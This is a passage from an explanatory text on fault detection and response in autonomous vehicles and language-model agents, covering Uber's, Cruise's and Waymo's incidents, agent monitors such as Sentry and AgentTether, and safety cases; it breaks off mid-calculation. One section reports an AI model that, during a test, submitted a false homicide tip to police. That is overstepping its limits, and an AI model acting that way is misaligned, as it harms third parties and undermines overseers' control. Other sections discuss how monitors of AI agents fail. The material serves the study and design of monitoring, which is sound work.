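The software relied on its tracking of nearby objects just before the impact to determine what type of impact it was. The pedestrian was by then so close that the car's body largely hid her from the lidar, its laser sensor, and the software had tracked her only intermittently. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

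Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the misdiagnosis mattered. After a collision, the software chose between pulling over and staying still based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases it would pull over. This reduces the risk of another vehicle hitting a car stopped in traffic, which may well be the main danger after a minor scrape, but when someone is trapped underneath, the main danger is that the car will move. Because of the misdiagnosis, the car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph.

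The car, like the delivery robot with its sensor alarms, should have stayed still unless it was very sure of its diagnosis, because waiting unnecessarily would only have blocked a lane for a while. But it paused for only a twentieth of a second, and it was already pulling over when remote assistants connected.

Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged this design. The 2025 blackout later showed why that criticism is understandable, but Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision is still justified. The car should also locate everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves.

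A monitor eventually stopped the car, although it had not diagnosed the problem either. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion and making a wheel slip, but the software detected only that the car was not moving as it should. Without this stop, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 cars and said that with the update, the car would have stayed still on October 2. The update fixes the car's response after the impact but would not have prevented the impact. According to Exponent, the car could have avoided touching the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The car's failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane was a contributing factor.

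Exponent identified no hardware or software failure as a cause. Safety engineers call this kind of problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that the parts work as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. Uber's car also reported no sensor or system failures. A monitor that checks only for broken parts would probably have found nothing wrong with either car.

### Waymo on the freeways, 2026

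Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. In the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction.

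Waymo says that in the Bay Area incidents its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first would be a detection problem and the second a decision problem, so the filing does not trace the incidents to a single stage.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars. It started installing new software on June 16 and began returning cars to the freeways on June 25. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down if they detected they might already be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and expanded what remote assistants could do if a car entered one.

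Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the company's November recall filing lists eight incidents of cars entering closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated the software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones a few days later, on November 9 according to Rivers. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described a three-car incident on November 5. It is unclear whether this was a separate event.

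On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". One car had tried to pass police who were holding back freeway traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

Waymo filed its two fleet-wide recalls on November 19. One concerns closed lanes, and for now Waymo is addressing it by keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo had fixed one problem before filing and was still working on the other.

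Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars detected the bus and started the right response, but ended it too early. An engineer would need to examine the condition that lets a stopped car move again, since better detection of buses might not help.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a weakness at another point in the loop. On a faster road, a car might detect a flooded lane that it could not safely cross, but slow down without stopping.

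The closed-lane incidents also came in clusters, with five in one day in Phoenix, seven in one day in the Bay Area and three in November. This suggests a common cause in the shared software. A fleet-wide monitor could close a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car ended up behind the cones. This would not protect workers from the first car, but it might keep the others out.

### Why three cases are not a rate

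These cases are useful because something went wrong, so they can't show how often the loop fails. They also involve three companies over eight years, and Uber's car was experimental and relied on a human operator. The accident record leaves out the roughly 50,000 times Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route before the crash, though those trips don't prove the cars were safe.

Rivers cites Waymo's own comparison, in which its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure could be true even if the cars have a serious problem on freeways, because an overall average can hide a concentrated danger. If human drivers were equally risky everywhere, a robotaxi could be ten times as dangerous as a human on the 1 mile in 1,000 that passes a lane closure, 95% safer on all other miles, and still 94% safer overall. Road workers could reasonably object to that average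 because it hides the added danger at lane closures, where they work.

Crash figures can also leave out safeguard failures. Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused a collision or injury, so they would not appear in a count of serious crashes. They are still evidence that a safeguard failed, and workers may have avoided injury only because nobody was in the way.

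Cruise estimated that its defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury to recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would expect one such collision every 10 to 100 weeks, even though the problem would be rare for any one car. The tenfold range shows how uncertain the estimate was.

### The limits of assigning a stage

Uber's car never identified the pedestrian, but failed diagnosis is only one way to explain the crash. An attentive operator, Volvo's emergency braking, or software that remembered her movement would each probably have prevented it. One investigator could reasonably blame the operator and another the braking design, using the same evidence. Knowing the outcome also makes the relevant signals stand out more than they would have among thousands of ordinary objects on earlier drives.

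Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a broader criticism in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Investigators often explain an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. She argues that where the chain begins and which events it includes are partly arbitrary. Chains also tend to lead to the last person who could have intervened, and they leave out the conditions that made several of the events likely at once.

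Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Every controller, whether software, a driver, a company or a regulator, acts on a process model, its picture of what it is supposed to control. Accidents can happen when that picture is wrong, even if no component breaks. The same analysis therefore applies to the organisation as well as the car.

| Controller | Process model | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software | An object that was standing still or following the next lane | A woman walking across the road |
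| Uber's management | An attentive operator would catch what the software missed | The operator was often looking down, and supervisors rarely checked the cabin videos |
| Cruise's software | A side collision | A pedestrian under the car |
| Cruise's incident team | A minor collision | A severe injury, made worse by the dragging |

The organisational rows cover causes that lie outside the stages of the loop. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. Its software relied on the operator in an emergency, and the change made the operator's job harder. At Cruise, remote assistants saw the pedestrian on the bonnet almost immediately, but nobody passed this on to the crisis team, which did not establish that the car had dragged her until more than six hours later.

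Leveson's method also classifies the ways a control action can be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, as when Uber's software did not brake hard, or give a harmful one, as when Cruise's car pulled over. A command can also come too late or end too soon, as with the stops for school buses. Investigators can use these categories to describe a failure without deciding whether detection or diagnosis caused it.

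The systems view also has weaknesses. An analyst still has to choose which organisations to include and can still be misled by hindsight. If every level of a company and its regulators contributed, the analysis may produce a long list of recommendations with no indication of which would prevent the most harm. A claim such as "the safety culture was inadequate" can also be hard to test, whereas engineers can replay a recorded crash with one rule changed and see whether the car stops.

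The two approaches work better together. A stage-by-stage account suggests specific changes, which engineers can test on recordings of other incidents and on ordinary drives, where unnecessary braking would show up. The organisational account helps explain why nobody made the changes earlier. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its prediction and braking software. It also put a second operator back in the car, installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away, and made its safety department independent of the software development teams.

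## The loop in language-model agents

A language-model agent works in a cycle. The model writes reasoning and calls a tool, such as a web search or a payment function. The tool returns a result, which the model reads before its next step. One task may take dozens of steps.

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated bank. A customer wants to deposit a $25 cheque and then close an account. The agent calls the deposit function but leaves out the amount, so the deposit fails, and the account has to stay open until the deposit goes through. The agent keeps repeating the faulty call. When it reviews its attempt, it attributes the failure to the account information instead of the missing amount.

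Many different sequences of calls would satisfy the customer, so engineers can't write an equation for a healthy run the way they can for a heater. Learned robot policies have the same problem, but agents are easier to monitor in one respect. Tool calls have a required format, so a simple program can catch the missing amount.

Errors often surface long after their cause. Zhao and colleagues studied 78 failed banking runs in which the agent had made a wrong tool call or omitted a necessary one. In 62 of them, the first such error came up to 26 required steps before the step at which the run failed. An early error also tends to produce several later ones, so the part of the record with the most errors may be far from the cause.

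Some actions, such as sending a payment or an email, can't be undone. For these, the time to criticality ends when the tool call runs, so only a check before the call can prevent the harm. The monitor is often itself a language model, sometimes the same one as the agent. It reads much the same text, so a false statement that misled the agent may also mislead the monitor.

### How Sentry works

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, describe a monitor that covers the whole loop, from detection to a check that the response worked. The Stanford group published it in October 2026. At each step of the agent's work, Sentry does the following:

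1. A detector reads the task, the required action format, the current action and the five most recent cycles of reasoning, action and result. It has no access to the benchmark's score.
2. If the action doesn't fit the format, Sentry returns it to the agent with the error and asks for a corrected action.
3. If the format is right, the detector looks for signs that the agent is stuck or that its reasoning doesn't match the evidence. If it finds none, Sentry does nothing.
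4. If it finds a problem, Sentry writes a short diagnosis and retrieves up to five lessons from similar failures. The agent receives both as guidance for its next step.
5. After ten more cycles, a verifier judges whether the problem has stopped. Sentry stores a new lesson only if it has.

| Failure type | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid action | A missing argument, or a tool that doesn't exist | The agent rewrites the action |
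| Lack of progress | Repeating a search, planning without acting, stopping too early | Guidance for the next step |
| Poor reasoning or grounding | Inventing a fact, drifting from the task, acting against its own reasoning | Guidance for the next step |

Sentry shows the agent a lesson only when it applies. One lesson from a simulated shop is that if a search keeps returning the same irrelevant page, the agent should change one part of the query. When Ji and colleagues showed the agent the whole collection of lessons all the time, its average score in the shop fell from 0.364 to 0.296. A rule against stopping too early, for example, helps an agent that is about to give up but can distract one that has already found the right product.

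### What Sentry gained

Ji and colleagues mainly tested Sentry with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, as the agent, detector and verifier. They used 50 tasks for software repair and 100 for each of the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark and measure | Agent alone | Best rival monitor | With Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, average score for purchases (0 to 1) | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld, checks passed in tasks using apps | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
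| SWE-bench Lite, software problems fixed | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay, steps completed in web tasks | 42% | 69% | 74% |

If purchases are irreversible, a customer spending real money might prefer no purchase to an imperfect one, but WebShop gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the customer's requirements. Without Sentry, the agent bought something in 23 of 100 tasks and earned full marks in 6. With Sentry, it bought something in 79 and earned full marks in 14, so imperfect purchases rose from 17 to 65. Some of Sentry's lessons encourage this, such as an instruction to commit when only one or two actions are left.

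To measure the effect of the guidance itself, the researchers made two copies of each of 200 runs at the moment Sentry offered it. One copy received the guidance and the other continued without it. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of the guided copies and 33.5% of the unguided copies. The guided copy had the better final score in 74 pairs and the worse one in 25, and the rest tied.

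Guidance can lower an agent's performance when the agent doesn't need it. When Ji and colleagues removed the test for whether the agent needed help, its WebShop score fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 it achieved without help.

Two members of the research team also judged 200 excerpts without knowing whether Sentry had intervened. They agreed with 86% of its decisions on whether to intervene and 82% of its verdicts on recovery. The 86% figure combines false alarms and misses, so it doesn't give a rate for either. Runs with Sentry used 54% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than runs of the agent alone. Sentry added 46 seconds per task on Mind2Web Replay but saved 32 seconds on software repair, probably because the agent spent less time in loops.

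### Finding the responsible step

Sentry's detector looks back only five cycles, so it can miss earlier causes. AgentTether examines the whole record of a run after it has failed. It links consecutive steps and steps that share a detail, such as an account number or an error message. One detector, trained on 21,143 successful runs from other sources, scores how unusual each step is in its context. A second looks for steps that stand out within the run. A language model then reads the suspicious parts, names a cause and writes guidance for the next attempt.

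The suspicious parts included the first wrong or missing action in 56 of the 78 banking failures. AgentTether's top candidate was less precise, a median of 5.5 steps from that action. A rule based only on how recent a step was did almost as well, with a median of 6.0 steps. Zhao and colleagues call the test conservative because AgentTether may correctly pick an earlier step where the agent began to drift.

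AgentTether fixed 69% of 123 failed tasks in banking, retail and air travel, compared with 43% for up to three plain retries per task. As with the robot-arm system DiMuRe, a response can help even when the diagnosis is inexact.

Agents can also stop following good guidance partway through a new attempt. By the fifth tool call, they had broken at least one instruction in 29% of runs, and by the thirteenth, in more than half. AgentTether therefore monitors the new attempt and adds reminders. With reminders, the agent completed 13 more banking tasks but failed 3 that it had completed with guidance alone. It received an average of 29 interventions in those 3 tasks, compared with 11 in the 13 successes. Repeated warnings about a necessary action may have made it replan instead of acting.

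*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) breaks the diagnosis into smaller questions. Its system, AgentScope, also turns the record into a graph. It then runs a separate check for each of ten failure types, mostly by asking a language model a narrow question, such as whether a tool call matches the purpose stated just before it. A final stage chooses the failure that best explains the bad outcome.

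On 303 runs with deliberately inserted failures, AgentScope found the exact step in 30% of cases with GPT-4o and 31% with GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.1 read the whole record at once, it found the step in only 3%. AgentScope named the right failure type in 44% to 46% of cases. Its advantage was less consistent on an older public dataset, where GPT-5.1 did about as well by simply going through the record step by step. (The 78% in the paper's introduction counts any answer within three steps of the right one.)

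Part of the difficulty is that "the responsible step" has no single meaning. The older dataset generally marks the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the one that decided the outcome. These differ if the agent corrected its first mistake and then failed for another reason. An engineer improving the agent may want to know about both. A system that rolls back a run needs to find the earliest mistake that still affects it, because restarting after that mistake would keep the bad information.

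### Checks without a second model

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested how much a monitor can do without asking a language model at all. One version comes close to a residual. From healthy runs, it learns to predict measurements of the next step, including a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its words and the type of action. The difference between prediction and measurement gives a surprise score *z*, and the monitor keeps a running total:

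*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *κ*)

The allowance *κ* lowers the total during ordinary steps. Suppose *κ* is 0.5 and the alarm sounds above 4. One odd step with a score of 2 raises the total from zero to only 1.5, but a run of steps that each score 1 triggers the alarm at the ninth. The method can detect problems that build up slowly and that no single step reveals, but it needs time. In runs collected from another project, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor caught only about 5% of all failures.

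The monitor also has to be calibrated to what is normal for each agent. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs and separated good runs from bad hardly better than chance.

Two simple checks did much better than the statistical monitor on tasks that ended in a calculated total. One recalculates the total from the tool results the agent received, and the other confirms that the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17%. On 120 new runs, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. They suit only tasks with a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls, and answering a complaint, for example, may involve neither.

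Exact checks can still cover many everyday failures. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly 38% of task failures in production agent systems to problems such as malformed output that the next program can't read. Its toolkit combines fixed rules with language-model judges.

When one of Dubey's checks failed, the system returned to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and reran the rest. This fixed 16% of 55 wrong runs when the agent received no further information, and 45% when it was told which check had failed. Supplying the check's detailed findings, which often included the correct total, fixed 36%, so the benefit did not come from giving the agent the answer. Across all 120 runs, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%.

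| System | What it detects | How it finds the step | What it changes | False alarms | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry | Invalid actions, lack of progress, poor reasoning | Reads the last five cycles | The next step | No separate rate | 54% more tokens |
| AgentTether | Causes in runs known to have failed, and drift during the retry | Graph, two detectors and a language model | The next attempt | Not measured | 13% fewer tokens than plain retries |
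| AgentScope | Ten failure types in failed runs | Graph and separate checks | Nothing | Not measured | About 25 to 750 seconds per run |
| Dubey's checks | Wrong totals and missing calls | Goes back to the last fact-gathering step | Reruns the rest of the task | 0 of 127 healthy runs | About one model call per run |

AgentTether and AgentScope have no measured false-alarm rate because their developers tested them only on runs that had failed. In service, something else would first have to detect the failure. The zero in the last row is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true rate of just over 2%.

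### What a rollback cannot restore

Dubey's system rebuilds the conversation as it stood at an earlier step. This is enough when the agent has only looked things up and added numbers. If the agent has sent an email, deleting the later steps from its record doesn't unsend it. The agent may send it again, because the record no longer shows the first one.

AgentTether's bank is a simulation, so a new attempt can begin with the original balances. In a real bank, the second attempt would start with the changes the first had made. AgentTether's supervision also usually comes after the action. In the 13 banking tasks that reminders helped to fix, every reminder arrived with a tool's result, so it could prevent a second wrong transfer but not the first.

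Irreversible actions therefore need a check before they run, and this check can be stricter than the one for a search, which is easy to repeat. A designer can also delay when an action becomes final. If a bank holds each payment for ten minutes before sending it, even a slow monitor or a person has time to cancel it. A delay doesn't help with actions that are useful only if they happen immediately, such as replying in a live conversation.

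### A false tip found after 72 days

On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model submitted false information through a police tip form during an automated test. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission in its test logs 72 days later, on September 28. Anthropic disclosed it on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

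The police received the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam filter limited the harm, but it was not part of Anthropic's safeguards.

The evidence was in the logs from the first day, so the delay was in examining them. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, making purchases, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that only enforced the listed prohibitions might have missed the tip. A broader rule, such as holding every submission to an outside website for approval, would have stopped it without any judgement about its content, but would also have caused many interruptions.

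Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This works like a safe state for the whole fleet. It doesn't require diagnosing each incident, but it also stops harmless tests that need real websites.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster safeguard. When a classifier flags unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is the right point to stop an irreversible action. But the tip came from a test in which Anthropic had given the model web pages to work on, so a classifier looking for unexpected access might not have flagged it.

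### When agents do the diagnosing

Companies also use agents to find faults in other systems. A large online service consists of many small programs, and a fault in one can spread to others. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) analysed 5,000 diagnostic runs by agents looking for the source of such faults. Nine agent designs each investigated the same 500 incidents, and one design did so with each of two models.

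The agents named the right source in 43% to 90% of incidents, depending on the design and model. Lu and colleagues also compared each agent's account of how the fault had spread with a path that people had checked. They scored the links between programs with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × correct links / (links claimed + actual links)

Suppose a fault spreads from program A to B to C to D. An agent names A as the source and lists all four programs, but reports that A affected each of the others directly. Only the link from A to B is right, so the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3), or 0.33, even though the agent located the fault.

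The best combination, a general-purpose research agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the source in 90% of incidents, but its links in those runs scored only 0.67 on average. The same agent with a cheaper Qwen model found the source in 79% of incidents and scored 0.66 on links in those runs. The stronger model located more faults but didn't give a noticeably fuller account of how they spread.

An incomplete account may be enough if restarting A fixes everything. But if C has stored corrupted data, an engineer who doesn't know the fault passed through C may leave the data there.

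The agent often reached a wrong diagnosis because it had not collected the evidence it needed. In 54% of the failed runs with Sonnet and 68% with Qwen, it claimed that one program had affected another without testing the connection. In 30% of the failed runs with Sonnet and 44% with Qwen, it treated silence as a sign of health. But a program may be silent because it has crashed, and a frozen sensor can mislead a monitor in the same way.

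The researchers used these patterns to build DiagGuard, which adds two safeguards to an existing agent. One addresses how the agent grounds its reasoning in evidence, and the other verifies its diagnosis. On two further sets of incidents, DiagGuard raised the share of correctly located faults by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across all tested combinations of agent, model and incident set. One set had only 57 incidents, so a gain of 3.5 points there means two more correct answers.

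### Is a second model enough?

A common proposal is to have another language model check the agent's work, and some evidence supports it. Sentry's detector was the same small model as the agent, yet its decisions about when to intervene usually matched people's. A model can therefore detect some failures in its own work when given a narrow question and the relevant evidence. In Dubey's experiments, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal.

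Overall, though, Gemini caught only 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy cases. It caught 18% of the cases in which the agent had received corrupted information, while Dubey's statistical monitor caught all of them. Dubey had originally assumed a judge that would catch 90% of failures. Under that assumption, a design that called the judge only after an alarm recovered 82% of the detections expected from judging every step. With the measured rates, it recovered 43%.

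Checking every action can also make an agent worse. Ji and colleagues, a competing team, tested AgentForesight, in which a language model audits each proposed action. It used 2.4 times as many tokens as the agent alone and left the WebShop score almost unchanged. With a larger model in both roles, the score fell from 0.192 to 0.091. The auditors in this test were general-purpose models, so a specially trained one might do better. But even an auditor that wrongly flags only 5% of healthy steps will raise at least one false alarm in 64% of healthy 20-step runs, if its errors are independent.

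AgentTether also shows that the second model's input matters. It used a model from a different family to analyse the failures, and the full system fixed 69% of them. When Zhao and colleagues removed the detector trained on successful runs but kept the second model, the system fixed 46%, only slightly more than the 43% fixed by plain retries.

Adding a third model may not help much either if it has the same weaknesses. Suppose half of all failures are drift, which each judge always catches, and half are corrupted information, which each catches 18% of the time. One judge catches 59% of failures. A second judge adds nothing if it misses exactly the same cases as the first. If the two err independently on corrupted information, together they catch 33% of those cases, or 66% of all failures. They would catch 83% if their misses were unrelated across all failures, but both are weak on the same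 half.

A different kind of check can cover that half, as the statistical monitor did in Dubey's comparison. But some errors leave no trace in the agent's record. If a tool returns a wrong but plausible exchange rate, the agent's reasoning and arithmetic can both be correct, and any number of models can review the record and approve the result. Finding the error requires another source for the exchange rate.

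## Using the loop in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For example, it can set out the reasons for deciding that delivery robots are safe enough to run on public pavements. Engineers start with one claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until a test, a calculation or an inspection can support each one.

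Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. A neural network detects people in its camera images and steers the robot around them. A separate monitor, with its own laser scanner and computer, brakes if anything solid comes within 2 metres of the robot's front. The company wants to claim that on the mapped pavements of one town, in daylight, the robot will not run into a pedestrian even if the network fails to detect one. It can use the fault management loop to divide that claim into parts.

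| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The monitor detects any person within 2 metres ahead | Trials with adults, children and wheelchair users in sun and rain |
| Diagnosis | After a stop, the robot can distinguish a clear path from a blocked scanner | Trials with known causes, such as mud on the scanner |
| Response | The brakes stop the robot within 0.4 metres, and it can safely stand still there | Brake tests with a full load on wet slopes, and a survey of the route |
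| Timing | Braking begins within 0.2 seconds of the person entering the zone | Worst-case measurements with the computer under heavy load |
| Independence | No single fault disables both the network and the monitor | A review of wiring and software, and tests that cut each power supply |

A monitor can stop a robot without diagnosing the problem, but the robot needs a diagnosis before it moves again. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped, but it misclassified the collision as a side impact and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

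An unstated assumption can easily get into the timing claim, in this case about how the pedestrian moves. With braking of 3 metres per second squared, the robot travels 0.3 metres before the brakes act and about 0.38 metres while braking, so 0.7 metres of warning is enough only if the pedestrian is standing still. If they walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the two need about 1.7 metres between them, which is why the zone is 2 metres long. A child running towards the robot at 4 metres per second would need about 3.5 metres, so the company must either extend the zone or say that the claim doesn't cover running children.

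### Inside and outside the operating context

The delivery robot's table covers one hazard. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for the whole argument. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. This is split into two claims, one about operation inside the context the system was designed for and one about what happens outside it.

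For the first claim, engineers list the hazardous scenarios and specify how the system must behave to control each one. They then turn this into requirements for the sensors, software and other parts. At each level of the design, they also look for ways the system could meet all its requirements and still be dangerous. Prompt words help with this search. "Intermittent" covers an object that the software keeps losing and finding again, and would have fit Uber's changing labels. "Erroneous but credible" covers wrong information that looks right, such as Cruise's supposed side collision.

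*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024) describes companion methods that treat errors in the system's model of the world separately from decisions that would be dangerous even if that model were perfect. It was unclear from Waymo's first recall over closed lanes which of these problems had occurred.

The claim about operation outside the intended context has three parts: the system must recognise when it is leaving that context, have a strategy that keeps the risk low outside it, and make the transition safely. Recognising the boundary is a separate detection problem. A car may have no way to measure directly whether rain is too heavy for its software, but it can use its automatic wiper sensor and treat the fastest wiper setting as the limit. A drone that can fly safely in winds of up to 15 km/h might turn back at 12 km/h to allow for measurement error. Near the boundary,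 a system may switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside", so Hawkins and colleagues suggest that it could treat itself as outside for a minimum period.

Much of this depends on lists, and testing everything on a list can't reveal what is missing from it. The template therefore marks the points where engineers must separately justify their confidence, for example that they have found all the relevant hazards. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that the engineers who accept a risk are often not the people exposed to it. For the delivery robot, those people would be pedestrians who never chose to share the pavement with it.

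SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and covers only the work done on a single system before deployment. A company with 800 robots that might all request help during the same blackout would need a further safety argument for the fleet.

### Guards and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote argument templates for the UK's defence laboratory, including one for a monitor that supervises a learned sensor. The monitor has up to three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks whether conditions suit the sensor, such as whether a camera has enough light. A health guard looks for signs that the sensor's neural network is performing poorly, and a behaviour guard checks the network's outputs against known limits.

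One possible health guard makes many altered copies of an image, mainly changing the features that most influenced the network's answer, and counts how often the answer stays the same. If the network gives its original answer for 80 of 100 copies, the confidence is 0.8. But a network may give an unfamiliar object the same wrong label every time, so this guard can't replace a check on the environment.

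The claims that each guard works do not by themselves show that the guards are enough together. The templates therefore include a "side claim" to justify the combination. They also make engineers write down defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. Several of Adelard's examples apply to the delivery robot:

| Defeater | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| The same conditions confuse the network and the monitor | Use a different kind of sensor and a separate computer |
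| The guard sometimes takes too long | Make the guard simpler |
| The guard intervenes so often that it creates new dangers | Simulate the whole system and adjust the balance of misses and false alarms |
| Tests missed part of the range of conditions | Run more tests, or restrict where the robot may go |

Some replies to defeaters weaken others. For instance, a simpler guard is faster but may raise more false alarms. If the engineers have no good reply to a defeater, they have to present the claim it challenges as an assumption, and whoever approves the robot can decide whether to accept it.

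### Letting a simple monitor carry the burden

The main attraction of the Simplex switch and similar designs is that the safety case no longer has to show that the neural network is nearly perfect, as long as the monitor reliably stops the robot whenever the network fails. No one can write down exactly what a large network must do to recognise every pedestrian, or prove that it does so, but engineers can specify a monitor such as a laser scanner that triggers a brake, and they can verify it much more thoroughly.

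Aviation engineers have a formal way of shifting the burden. They develop software to levels from A, the strictest, to E, and in some designs they can build the monitor to level A and the complex function only to level C. Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for doing this with a learned function in the most critical systems:

- The learned function must itself meet level C.
- The monitor must correctly detect all its failure conditions in all operating conditions.
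- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

They consider the third achievable in principle by keeping the monitor and the network separate, but find it unclear whether anyone can meet the first two. A monitor would therefore reduce the burden on the network without removing it. Where they are separated also matters, because if the monitor reads images that the network's software has already processed, that software must be as trustworthy as the monitor.

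For the delivery robot, the argument works only if the monitor covers the relevant hazards. A scanner at knee height may miss an overhanging branch or the drop at a kerb, and its beam may pass through glass. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot that could fail to detect translucent walls, so engineers propose adding a different type of sensor. Each new sensor addresses a known limitation but makes the monitor more complex.

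The monitor must also fail independently of the network. A separate sensor helps, but low sun or heavy rain can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. The two may also share a battery, or the same engineers may have forgotten to include wheelchairs in both sets of tests. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority of them will detect 99.1%. Suppose instead that all five miss the same 5% of objects, perhaps because none of the training data included them, and that their other misses are independent. Each sensor still detects 90%, so testing the sensors individually would show no difference, but the majority now misses 5.1% of objects instead of 0.9%.

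Finally, the robot needs a safe state that it can reach in time. Standing still is usually safe on a pavement but not halfway across a road. The robot could start crossing only when its camera and scanner are both working, and finish slowly if one fails on the way. The monitor must then detect that the robot is on a crossing, so the safety case must also include a claim about maps and positioning.

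### When the monitor needs learned perception

The laser scanner can detect that something solid is ahead, but it can't read a red light or a police officer's hand signal. A monitor that checked for these would have to interpret images, and the only good tools for that are learned models. The safety case would then rely on one network to check another, though nobody can fully verify either. Fenn and colleagues find a similar circularity in designs that accept more uncertainty in low-risk situations, because recognising a low-risk situation is itself a perception problem.

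Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because guards need more assurance than the sensor they protect. This works when a simpler check is enough. The delivery robot's monitor doesn't have to identify pedestrians because it brakes whether or not the object ahead is one, though this means it also brakes for a drifting plastic bag. No equally simple check would reveal that a network has mistaken a red light for a green one, although a map of known traffic lights could at least show that a light should be there.

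Another reply is to rely on a combined model of the surroundings instead of any single sensor. The system predicts what each sensor should report next and compares the prediction with the actual reading. If one camera's readings differ from the predictions while the other sensors' readings match, the camera is probably faulty. If many sensors' readings differ at once, something in the surroundings has probably changed. When the sensor data don't show whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian, the system can consider both possibilities and choose an action that is safe for either. Uber's software needed something close to this. But the sensors may all miss the same unfamiliar object, so the argument still needs evidence that their errors are sufficiently independent.

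Proponents of *model-centred assurance*, which Fenn and colleagues mention but do not assess, oppose giving the monitor separate sensors. They argue that the main system will always have better sensors, so the monitor should build its model from the same inputs. This may give the monitor a better model of the world, but the same bad input can then affect both systems.

Engineers can also accept a learned monitor and claim only that it is reliable to a stated degree, not that it is correct. A monitor that catches half of a network's mistakes may be well worth having. But the evidence for the monitor, like the evidence for the network, has to come largely from testing, so the monitor loses the advantage of being easy to verify.

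### Fault injection and 299 trials

Faults are too rare to wait for, so engineers cause them on purpose, a method called fault injection. For the delivery robot, they might cover the camera, freeze its image, delay the scanner's data or cut a power supply, and then check whether the loop responds correctly and in time. Simulation lets them run many trials cheaply and without endangering anyone, while trials on the real robot include effects that the simulator may leave out, such as vibration.

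Suppose the engineers inject 299 faults and the monitor detects all of them. If its true miss rate were 1%, the probability of detecting all 299 would be:

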